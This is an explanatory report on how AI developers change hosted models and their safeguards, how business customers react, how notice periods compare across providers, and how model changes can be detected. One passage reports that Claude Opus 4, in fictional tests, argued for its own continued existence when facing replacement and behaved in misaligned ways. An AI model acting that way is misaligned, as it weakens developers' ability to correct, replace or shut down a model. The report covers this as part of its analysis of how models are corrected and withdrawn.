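# Business customers and developers' changes to AI models: stability, safeguards and bargaining power

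## What business customers buy, and what a developer can change

Many organisations use large language models that run on servers belonging to the developer (the company that trains a model and decides how it behaves) or to its cloud partner. These business customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and pay for what they use. Banks, software firms and government departments build products and procedures around these models, but the developer can still change the models, sometimes with months of notice and sometimes with same-day notice.

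Customers' response matters most when the change affects a safeguard. A safeguard is anything that stops or limits harmful use, such as refusals that the developer trained into the model, filters that run outside it, or monitoring. A customer might oppose dropping a safeguard, press the developer to loosen it, or accept whatever model comes next as long as the work gets done. The question is which of these customers actually do, and whether it makes any difference to the developer.

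In an invented example, an insurer receives a few thousand claims a day. A hosted model reads each one and assigns it to a queue: pay at once, ask for documents, send an adjuster, or refer to the fraud team. Staff spent three months writing the model's instructions and comparing its choices with those people had made on 5,000 old claims. When the two agreed often enough, the head of claims signed off, but that approval covers only this model, behaving as it did during the test.

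### The layers of a hosted model

The insurer tested several things at once, and the developer can change each of them separately.

The bottom layer is the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. A snapshot is one fixed version of the weights, usually with a date in its name. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, offers a snapshot under the name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. It also accepts the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5, which is an alias, a name that the developer can point to a newer snapshot. Anthropic's *Models overview*, in a 2025 version, told customers that aliases typically moved within a week of a new release, and recommended specific versions for live applications. Version pinning means asking for a named snapshot, so that the model stays the same until the customer switches. An insurer that used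 the alias could find its fraud queue twice as long after a model change it hadn't scheduled.

The insurer might also pay for a fine-tune, a version of the model trained further on the insurer's old claims. The insurer would have less ownership of it than it might seem, because when OpenAI withdraws a base model, it also withdraws every fine-tune built on it, according to *Deprecations*, the page where the company announces withdrawals.

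Pinning a model fixes its weights but not the software around it. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change. If a pinned model starts to behave differently, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an update to one of these parts.

The instructions and settings a developer applies can also change how well a product works. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium on 4 March 2026 because the screen seemed to freeze while the model worked. On 16 April it added a standing instruction to be less wordy. Anthropic found that this instruction, combined with other changes to the prompt, made the code worse, and withdrew it four days later. The model weights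 had not changed, and customers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected. The insurer's exposure therefore depends on whether it built its own claims tool or bought a finished product.

API customers can also lose settings they control, however. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists three parameters, including "temperature", that control how random the choice of each next word is. Newer Claude models reject any value but the default, and the API version dated 21 October 2026 removes the parameters. Anthropic advises customers to steer the model with written instructions instead. Suppose the insurer had set the temperature to zero so that the same claim would nearly always go to the same queue. It would lose that control when it moved to a newer model, no matter how well the new model sorted claims.

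The developer also decides which of the customer's instructions the model should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, lists a small set of hard rules that neither business customers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. The insurer can have the model describe injuries in blunt clinical detail only as long as OpenAI keeps that subject among the defaults.

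Filters are separate from the model, so a developer can change them without changing the model itself. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two have the same underlying model. They differ mainly in their filters and in who can use them. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's filters include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

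After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also causes more false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request, during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 notifies the user when a request is blocked and passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the insurer's claims desk used a model with such a filter, a policyholder's account of a ransomware attack might go to a model that the head of claims never tested.

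A developer can stop customers from using a model for a particular purpose without changing its outputs, either through its usage policy (the written rules on what customers may do with the model) or through other conditions of access. Starting with Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it conceded that this "carries real costs for us with customers". An insurer that had promised claimants not to let suppliers keep their medical details would have to give up the model or break the promise.

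The last layer is availability. A developer deprecates a model when it announces a withdrawal date, and retires the model on that date, after which requests fail. Developers retire models partly to save money, because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number, as Anthropic explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Developers normally give months of notice, but OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, and an outside order can eliminate the notice. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off every customer of both models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

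### Backing from outside the developer

A developer would hardly notice one insurer's objection to any of these changes, but the same objection from several thousand firms could affect its decision. When a group outside the developer benefits from a model's present behaviour and can harm the developer for changing it, the model has support that the developer does not control. The harm may be lost revenue, a contract claim, a complaint to a regulator or bad press.

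Such backing could do good. A developer may weaken a safeguard for poor reasons, such as to win users from a less strict rival, please a government or save money on monitoring. Management can overrule staff who object, but not customers who are free to take their money elsewhere. Those customers don't need to care about the public to help. The insurer may defend a safeguard simply because it keeps abusive replies away from policyholders.

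The same backing could also stop a developer from correcting a faulty model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when a model proves dangerous after release: block particular users, cap the number of requests, remove capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. Any of these can hurt customers who have done nothing wrong, and a shutdown may break their products and send them to a competitor. O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected the problem to grow as more customers adopted models for more sensitive work, with customers and shareholders, and possibly regulators, giving developers reasons not to act. They cited two early withdrawals. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much could depend on either.

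The withdrawal of Fable 5 does not show whether they were right. Anthropic withdrew the model within hours of a legal order, although by its own account the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. But the order compelled it to act, and the model had been on sale for only three days. A harder test would be whether a developer would act on its own judgement against a model that hospitals and insurers had used for a year.

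The models' own behaviour could make that test harder. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values, and that it resorted to misaligned behaviour when it had no other option. A developer that tried to withdraw such a model might also face customers pressing to keep it for ordinary commercial reasons.

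O'Brien and colleagues propose ways to make a faulty model easier to correct. Developers can write the right to restrict a model into their contracts, prepare a substitute model, and keep a list of safety-critical customers who retain access when others lose it. These measures would also make it easier for a developer to drop a good safeguard, since customers would have less to lose and weaker grounds to object.

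The insurer pays the same to retest the model whether the developer has fixed a defect or removed a safeguard to please somebody. Customers who object only to that cost will therefore resist good and bad changes alike. Customers act as a check on the developer only if they mind losing a safeguard more than they mind other changes, and that depends on what they want from the model.

### Four things a customer may want

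A customer may want the same behaviour as before, because it has tested that behaviour and arranged its work around it. It may want looser limits, as the insurer's fraud team would if the model kept refusing to discuss how people stage car accidents. It may want tighter limits, as the legal department would if the model had begun to tell claimants what a court would award them. Or it may want any replacement that passes its tests. One company can hold several of these wishes at once, in different departments. They predict different reactions:

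| The customer wants | If the developer weakens a safeguard | If the developer strengthens a safeguard | If the developer replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same behaviour | Objects, if its own outputs change | Objects, if its own outputs change | Objects, or asks for more time |
| Looser limits | Welcomes the change | Objects | Asks whether the new model refuses less |
| Tighter limits | Objects | Welcomes the change | Asks whether the new model is stricter |
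| Any replacement that passes its tests | Reruns the tests | Reruns the tests | Reruns the tests, then moves |

Only a customer who wants tighter limits defends a safeguard for its own sake. A customer who wants the model's behaviour to stay the same may happen to defend one, but only if the safeguard affects its own work. A filter against bioweapons questions doesn't affect claims for dented bumpers, so the insurer would probably not notice if the developer removed it.

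People easily mistake the wish for stable outputs for loyalty to a particular model. Some users do have that loyalty, and Anthropic's support page for people whose model has gone acknowledges that the experience of one particular model is "intrinsically important to many users". The two kinds of customer would respond differently to another model that gave the same answers for half the price. The insurer would accept at once, while someone attached to the old model's character may well refuse. Until such an offer comes, both behave alike: they pin the old version, put off the move and complain about the retirement date. A customer who wants stable outputs also wants the faults to stay the same. Suppose the old model always sent hail damage claims to the wrong queue and a clerk moved them to the right one every morning. If the developer fixed the fault without telling the customer, the clerk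 would start moving claims out of the right queue.

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of what dissatisfied customers do. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to get the product changed, which he called voice. When customers leave, managers see revenue fall but aren't told why. Complaints explain the problem, but they take effort, and managers can ignore them if nobody is likely to leave. Exit and voice can also work against each other. Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained loudest had already switched to road transport.

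For the insurer, exit means moving to another developer or to an open-weight model, which it can download and run itself. Either way, it must pay to write new instructions, repeat the tests on the 5,000 old claims, and get a new signature. Whether its threat to leave is credible depends largely on how these switching costs compare with the harm from the change. Customers who cannot leave at all have only voice. strategy+business' *Exit strategies*, an article on Hirschman's ideas, gives the example of fund managers who must hold every stock in an index and so cannot sell shares in a badly run company. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, slows exit and strengthens voice. High switching costs also slow exit, but a customer who stays only because of them will leave when they fall.

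Two episodes from 2026 are examples of voice, although the complaints came from users in general and not only businesses. Users complained about Claude Code for six weeks. Anthropic at first had trouble telling these complaints from normal feedback, and neither its own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the faults. It eventually traced the causes and reversed the changes, restoring the earlier behaviour as users had asked. The complaints about Fable 5 concerned a safeguard. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the filters too broad, but within three weeks, with the US government pressing for tighter limits, it had made them broader still. It promised to reduce the false alarms over time.

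We cannot infer either outcome from the volume of complaint alone. A customer with little at stake can complain loudly, and one that asks for an old model back may care about that model's safeguards or only about its own test results. For any customer facing a changed model, we therefore need to know what it stood to lose, which of the four things it asked for, and whether it got it.

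## Version pinning and what it keeps fixed

A customer that wants a model to behave as it did before usually starts by pinning a specific snapshot. An insurer that does this can choose when its claims desk moves to a newer snapshot, as long as it moves before the developer retires the pinned one. If the insurer uses an alias instead, the developer chooses the date.

It isn't always obvious whether a model name is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its snapshot names with the 4.6 generation of Claude models, so claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the second name is a moving pointer. Other developers' undated names may well be aliases. Pan warns in *The Model EOL Clock* that OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and Google's gemini-1.5-pro both lead to whatever version the developer currently designates,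 and that the Google name switched to a new version on the day that version launched. An engineer who assumed that OpenAI's undated names were fixed, as Anthropic's newer ones are, would therefore not have pinned a version.

### What can change under a pinned name

Fable 5 kept its name when Anthropic added its stricter classifier, so customers that had pinned the model got the new classifier anyway. Anthropic's API does label the classifier's refusals with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and customers can choose to have refused requests run again on another model.

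Anthropic's billing policy hints at how often its filters wrongly refuse requests. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, the company resumed charging on 24 September 2026 for requests refused before any output in three categories, including "bio", because it measured few false refusals there. It still doesn't charge for such refusals in other categories, including "cyber", which suggests that false refusals remain more common for "cyber" requests.

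A provider can also tighten safeguards in the tools around a model. On 7 October 2026 Anthropic restricted the web-fetching tool in Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for programs that carry out long tasks. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in the session, for example in a user's message or a search result. This makes it harder for an attacker to extract data, but an agent that composes an address itself now gets an error, whichever model it runs on.

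Anthropic has also deliberately changed how pinned models choose their words. When two words would work equally well, a random number normally determines which one the model uses. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company now derives that number from a secret key and the preceding few words, which leaves a pattern that anyone with the key can detect. Anthropic made this change to comply with the EU's AI Act. Models launched from 2 August 2026 carry the watermark from the start, but Anthropic is also adding it to older ones, including Sonnet 4.6 on 3 November. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also lists Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, whose snapshot names include dates.

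Anthropic says its internal tests showed that watermarking had no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites a Google DeepMind trial on live Gemini traffic, in which users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary answers did not differ significantly. The insurer has little reason to worry, since its model only returns the name of a queue. But Anthropic tells customers that it doesn't update the weights or configuration of a named model, and a customer could reasonably have understood that promise to cover how the model selects words.

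### Settings that the developer removes

The three settings that Anthropic is withdrawing affect how the model picks the next word, based on the probability it gives each candidate. "Top_k" limits the choice to a fixed number of the most probable candidates, "top_p" limits it to the most probable candidates whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, and "temperature" adjusts how strongly the model favors likely candidates. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable word.

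To keep these settings, the insurer needs a second pin. Every request to Anthropic also states an API version, which fixes the format of requests and answers. Within one version, as Anthropic's *API versions* sets out, the company preserves existing input and output parameters. The version before October 2026 dated from June 2023, so customers had three years of stability. Even so, staying on it protects the temperature setting only if the customer also stays on an older model, as Anthropic explains in its list of deprecations:

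| API version | Model | A request with temperature set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Claude 4.6 or earlier | Works |
| June 2023 | Claude 4.7 or later | Fails with an error |
| October 2026 | Any | Fails with an error |

The insurer could lose the temperature setting without changing the model name. Most programmers reach the API through a software library that fills in the API version, and the libraries that Anthropic released on 21 October 2026 send the new version by default. A routine library update could therefore stop the claims desk's work until somebody removed the setting from the code.

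A customer that gets an error at least knows that something has changed. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many developers' models, accepts the withdrawn settings for Claude Sonnet 5 but ignores them. The insurer's requests would succeed there, but some claims might start going to different queues from one run to the next. Resellers also make changes of their own. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of the settings for how much effort Claude models put into reasoning. On that day it began passing the setting on for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so a customer that had been requesting low effort without getting it would have started to get it.

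Pinning also lets changes pile up. A customer that moves from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 loses the sampling settings, the old way of budgeting the model's reasoning and the option of writing the first words of the model's answer. The new model also counts more tokens (the units in which developers bill) for the same text. In the forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, one programmer complained that similar changes in Opus 4.7 "deserved a deprecation window, not a same-day hard cutover". Customers who stayed on Opus 4.6 were unaffected that day, but they will have to adapt to the same changes before it is retired.

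### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known study of changing models compared two snapshots. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 0.1 to keep randomness low. Some of their results for GPT-4 were:

| Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
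|---|---|---|
| Tells prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Returns code that runs and passes its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Same code, after removal of any extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Answers questions that need several sources | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Passes questions from a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answers sensitive questions it should refuse | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answers them when the user attempts a jailbreak | 78.0% | 31.0% |

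The two rows on code explain much of the alarm the study caused. In June GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks meant for on-screen display. The code itself had improved, but a program that tried to run the whole answer would fail. An even smaller change caused failures when Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 followed that instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because it had begun to capitalise the word.

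The change in average score understated how many answers changed. On the medical exam, the score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of the answers were different because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. Not all such differences come from the update, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Chen and colleagues checked this with GPT-3.5 on opinion surveys. Two runs of the March snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June snapshot on 7.0%, while 27% of answers changed between the snapshots.

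In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the study's first version, which had tested the models only on prime numbers. They distinguished a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its behaviour, meaning how it responds to a particular prompt. Capabilities come mostly from pre-training, the long first stage of training, which a developer does only once for a given model. Later fine-tuning is cheap and can change behaviour a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite numbers and concluded that none of the four versions could test for primes. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

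Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and the drop from 84% to 51% comes from this fairer set. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only composites with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84% on the revised test, as GPT-4 did in March. The revised figures are therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's reading, though they don't prove that GPT-4 worked this way.

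Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that changed behaviour can break a product as badly as lost capability. Changed behaviour is easier to fix, however. The insurer can strip formatting marks with a line of code or rewrite an instruction that has stopped working, but no instruction will restore an ability the model has lost.

Chen and colleagues' study is not evidence against pinning, though people often cite it as if it were. Pan, for instance, describes GPT-4's results as changing under "the same model identifier". Chen and colleagues requested two dated snapshots, and a customer pinned to the March snapshot would have kept that version's 84% score. The customers at risk were those who had not pinned or who used ChatGPT itself. *ChatLog* (2023), which recorded ChatGPT's results over several months, found sudden changes between March and April and again between June and July. ChatGPT's score for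 answering questions about a given passage fell from 58% to 48% in the first of these changes. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger issue.

### Checking which model an endpoint serves

A customer may want to know whether the model behind a name is still the one it approved. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical test for this that needs only the text of the answers. The customer sends about 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each, from a trusted copy of the model and from the service it wants to check. It then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts the matches. If both sets of answers come from the same model, an answer from one set should resemble answers from the other set as closely as it resembles those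 from its own. The test measures the gap as

distance = (average match within the trusted set) + (average match within the checked set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

A distance well above zero means that the two sources differ. To estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce, the customer repeats the calculation many times on pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy.

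Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves by storing the weights at lower precision (which saves money) or adding a watermark. With ten answers per prompt, it caught the alteration in a median of 77.4% of trials. They then checked 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's services failed, as did several of Amazon's. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that would alter the answers, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, though the researchers say they shared nothing with the company before publication.

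A failed test doesn't show that the answers are worse. On a set of programming problems, this distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between services. Some distances were large, however. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as that model was from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 programming examples and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. Even after one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. A developer that retrains a model to strengthen one safeguard may likewise change the model's answers on unrelated tasks.

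Resellers may also misdescribe the models they sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' answers on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The paper also warns that passing the test doesn't prove that a service is honest, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

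With a closed model such as Claude, the insurer has no trusted copy to compare against. Its only option is to save a set of answers on the day the head of claims approves the model, before anything goes wrong, and test later answers against them.

### Three faults in August and September 2025

Developers can also change a pinned model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and hardware that served its models, while the weights stayed the same. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own adjustments.

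On 5 August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers misrouted many more, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users repeatedly got bad results while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of those who used Claude Code in the period had at least one message misrouted. For customers who used the same model through Amazon's cloud, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests.

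A wrong setting introduced on the Google chips on 25 August made three models occasionally produce characters that did not belong in the answer, such as Thai or Chinese in reply to an English question. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault traces back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software for the Google chips sometimes dropped the most probable next word when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed an error that made a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable words return completely wrong results under some conditions. Anthropic switched to a slower, exact method and said that a few customers might need to adjust their top_p setting.

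Anthropic's own tests missed all of these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users had been complaining since early August. On 12 September, 38 days after the misrouting began, Anthropic announced that it had identified the root causes, according to its incident report *Model output quality* (2025).

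The account comes from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company could check its percentages. But it includes several statements against the company's interest, and Anthropic says users' reports helped isolate the faults. Complaining worked here, but the customers and the developer both wanted the faults fixed. A customer who objects to an intended change doesn't have that advantage.

### How many test cases reveal a change

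How soon a customer notices a change depends on its size and on how many cases the customer tests. Suppose the insurer runs one set of claims through the old version and a separate set through the new one. The number of cases it needs for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a change where there is none, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

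If staff accept 95% of the old version's choices and 92% of the new version's, the bracket comes to 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211. Dividing by 0.03² and multiplying by 7.84 gives 1,055 cases per version. If false refusals double from 0.5% to 1%, the bracket is much smaller, at 0.014875, but so is the difference to be squared, and the result is 4,665 cases, or roughly 4,700. The same formula gives very different answers for the changes in GPT-4:

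| Change | Before | After | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's code runs as returned | 52% | 10% | 16 |
| GPT-4 answers sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 66 |
| Staff accept the insurer's model's choice | 95% | 92% | 1,055 |
| The insurer's model refuses a legitimate claim | 0.5% | 1% | 4,665 |

The insurer could use fewer claims by running the same ones through both versions and looking only at the answers that changed. In the best case, where every changed answer is worse, it would need about 260 claims to detect the drop in acceptance and about 1,580, still six times as many, to detect the rise in refusals.

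Few customers test on this scale. Pan recommends 50 to 100 carefully chosen examples. With 100 examples per version, a customer could reliably detect a fall from a 95% acceptance rate only if the rate dropped to about 83% or lower. Even a very large test would have missed the 2025 misrouting in its first weeks, when it affected 0.8% of requests. If staff had accepted only 70% of the misrouted answers, overall acceptance would have fallen from 95% to 94.8%. Detecting a drop that small takes about 190,000 cases per version.

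Customers will therefore usually notice a broken task well before a small change to a safeguard. Refusals by a filter outside the model are a partial exception because the API labels them, so customers can count them without asking staff to judge each answer. A customer with several thousand requests a day would notice a doubling within days if it tracked the count. Refusals that the model writes itself are harder to count because they look like any other answer.

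A false refusal also reveals only a safeguard that has become stricter. To find a weakened safeguard, a customer must send requests that the model ought to refuse. Chen and colleagues detected that GPT-4 had become more cautious by asking it 100 sensitive questions they had written for the purpose. The insurer's 5,000 old claims contain no such requests, so rerunning them would not reveal a weakened safeguard.

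## Retirement dates and notice periods at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pinning protects a customer only until the developer retires the snapshot. By then the insurer must have a tested replacement ready, and its staff took three months to prepare and test the first model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as versions adapted for chat or programming. OpenAI may withdraw a preview, an early version with "preview" in its name, on as little as two weeks' notice.

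OpenAI's notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Customers therefore have the least protection when OpenAI withdraws a model for safety reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI still said it would give "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases. By November it had dropped that sentence and cut the notice period for image generators from six months to three.

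Anthropic lists no safety exception, but its promise did not help Fable 5's customers when the government order arrived. Neither company's retirement policy covers changes to safeguards, such as the stricter classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5.

Anthropic also publishes a tentative date for each active model, before which it doesn't expect to retire the model. Fable 5's is 9 June 2027, a year after its launch. An insurer that adopts a model on launch day can therefore plan on about a year of use, while one that adopts it ten months later may get only a few months. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on 15 October 2026, so Anthropic can now announce its retirement at any time and switch it off 60 days later.

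### The notice each company has given

Anthropic's list of past deprecations gives the dates of every announcement since 2024. The ages below run from the date in each snapshot's name:

| Claude models | Announced | Retirement date | Notice in days | Age in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 and Instant | 4 Sept 2024 | 6 Nov 2024 | 63 | no date in name |
| Claude 2, 2.1 and Sonnet 3 | 21 Jan 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 | 17 (Sonnet 3) |
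| Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 | 22 |
| Sonnet 3.5 (two snapshots) | 13 Aug 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 76 | 16 and 12 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 114 | 12 |
| Haiku 3.5 | 19 Dec 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 62 | 16 |
| Haiku 3 | 19 Feb 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 60 | 25 |
| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 | 13 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Sept 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 | 14 |
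| Opus 4.5 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 | 15 |

Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Sonnet 4.5. Judging by its tentative date, Sonnet 5.5 went on sale only two days before Anthropic announced the retirement. A customer could have started testing Sonnet 5 three months earlier, but Anthropic no longer recommends that model as the replacement.

OpenAI's notice has varied more. These are some of the entries in its older and current lists:

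| OpenAI models | Announced | Shutdown date | Notice in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (early programming models) | 20 Mar 2023 | 23 Mar 2023 | 3 |
| GPT-4-32k | 6 June 2024 | 6 June 2025 | 365 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 91 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | 26 Sept 2025 | 26 Mar 2026 | 181 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 184 |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 |
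| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 |

GPT-5's customers got three times as much notice as Sonnet 4.5's. Customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months, half of the six that OpenAI promises for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI may have had a safety or compliance concern. Customers' contracts determine whether they could claim anything for the missing three months.

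Digital Matters, a trade blog, warns that these models may still be running in website plug-ins set up in 2024 and not updated since. The last weeks of the notice period fall over Christmas and New Year. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token than all four models, but it reasons before answering by default, which can raise the total cost, slow the answers and break older code. Switching is harder for customers with fine-tuned models, because those models stop working on the same day and OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning.

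Customers have also had trouble working out what a notice covers. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification needed*, a customer with a pinned GPT-5 mini snapshot in production asked whether the undated name would remain available. In August OpenAI listed only the dated snapshot, but by November it listed both names. Anthropic has stated since September 2026 that a retirement includes the undated name.

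### Schedules at the cloud companies

A customer that buys the same model from a cloud company may have a different deadline. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least 12 months on sale and six months' notice. AWS has kept Claude models running well beyond Anthropic's own dates:

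| Model | Retirement at Anthropic | Retirement at Bedrock | Extra days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2026 | 28 Apr 2026 | 68 |
| Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | 121 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2026 | 8 Jan 2027 | 156 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Nov 2026 | 8 Apr 2027 | 129 |

The date for Sonnet 3.7 comes from AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. Some regions kept it until November.

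After at least three months of notice, a model can enter "public extended access", during which the developer sets the price. AWS tells customers to expect an increase. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a personal blog, gives the extended rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

AWS hasn't given six months' notice in every region. In Mumbai and Singapore, it moved Haiku 3 to its "legacy" list on 10 October 2026 and set its retirement for 13 November, 34 days later, though customers there had the model two months longer than those in the United States. For models launched since September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* allows a notice period of either six months, which is usual, or 45 days. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is subject to OpenAI's terms instead, including the exception for safety and compliance.

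Google Cloud sells Claude in two forms. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the one Anthropic manages, and Google sets a separate schedule for the one it manages. Claude on Microsoft's cloud also follows Anthropic's dates.

For most other models, Microsoft sets the retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and sends a reminder at least 60 days before it. It can retire a model sooner over security or compliance problems. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, on the grounds that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers move. On the retirement date, it switches standard customers to the replacement automatically. A customer can refuse the switch, but then its requests fail, so the insurer would have to either accept a model it might not have tested or lose service.

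Microsoft's retirement dates can also fall before the developer's. It moved standard customers off the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, while OpenAI scheduled that snapshot to shut down in January 2027. But under its May 2026 schedule, Microsoft would keep running fine-tunes of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's cut-off.

Databricks, a data-analysis company that resells models, gives customers 30 or 90 days' notice, according to its *AI models maintenance policy*. If a developer allows only two weeks, Databricks tries to redirect requests to a similar model for the rest of the period, as long as the price is the same and the new model is backwards compatible. It redirected requests for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro from 26 March to 7 June 2026. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026) gave the same March date for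 Gemini 3 Pro and warned customers that requests to a deprecated model would fail.

Redirecting requests from a retired model to another model prevents an outage, but the customer no longer gets the version it pinned. A customer that must be able to identify which model made a decision might prefer that the request return an error.

### Business demand and the length of notice

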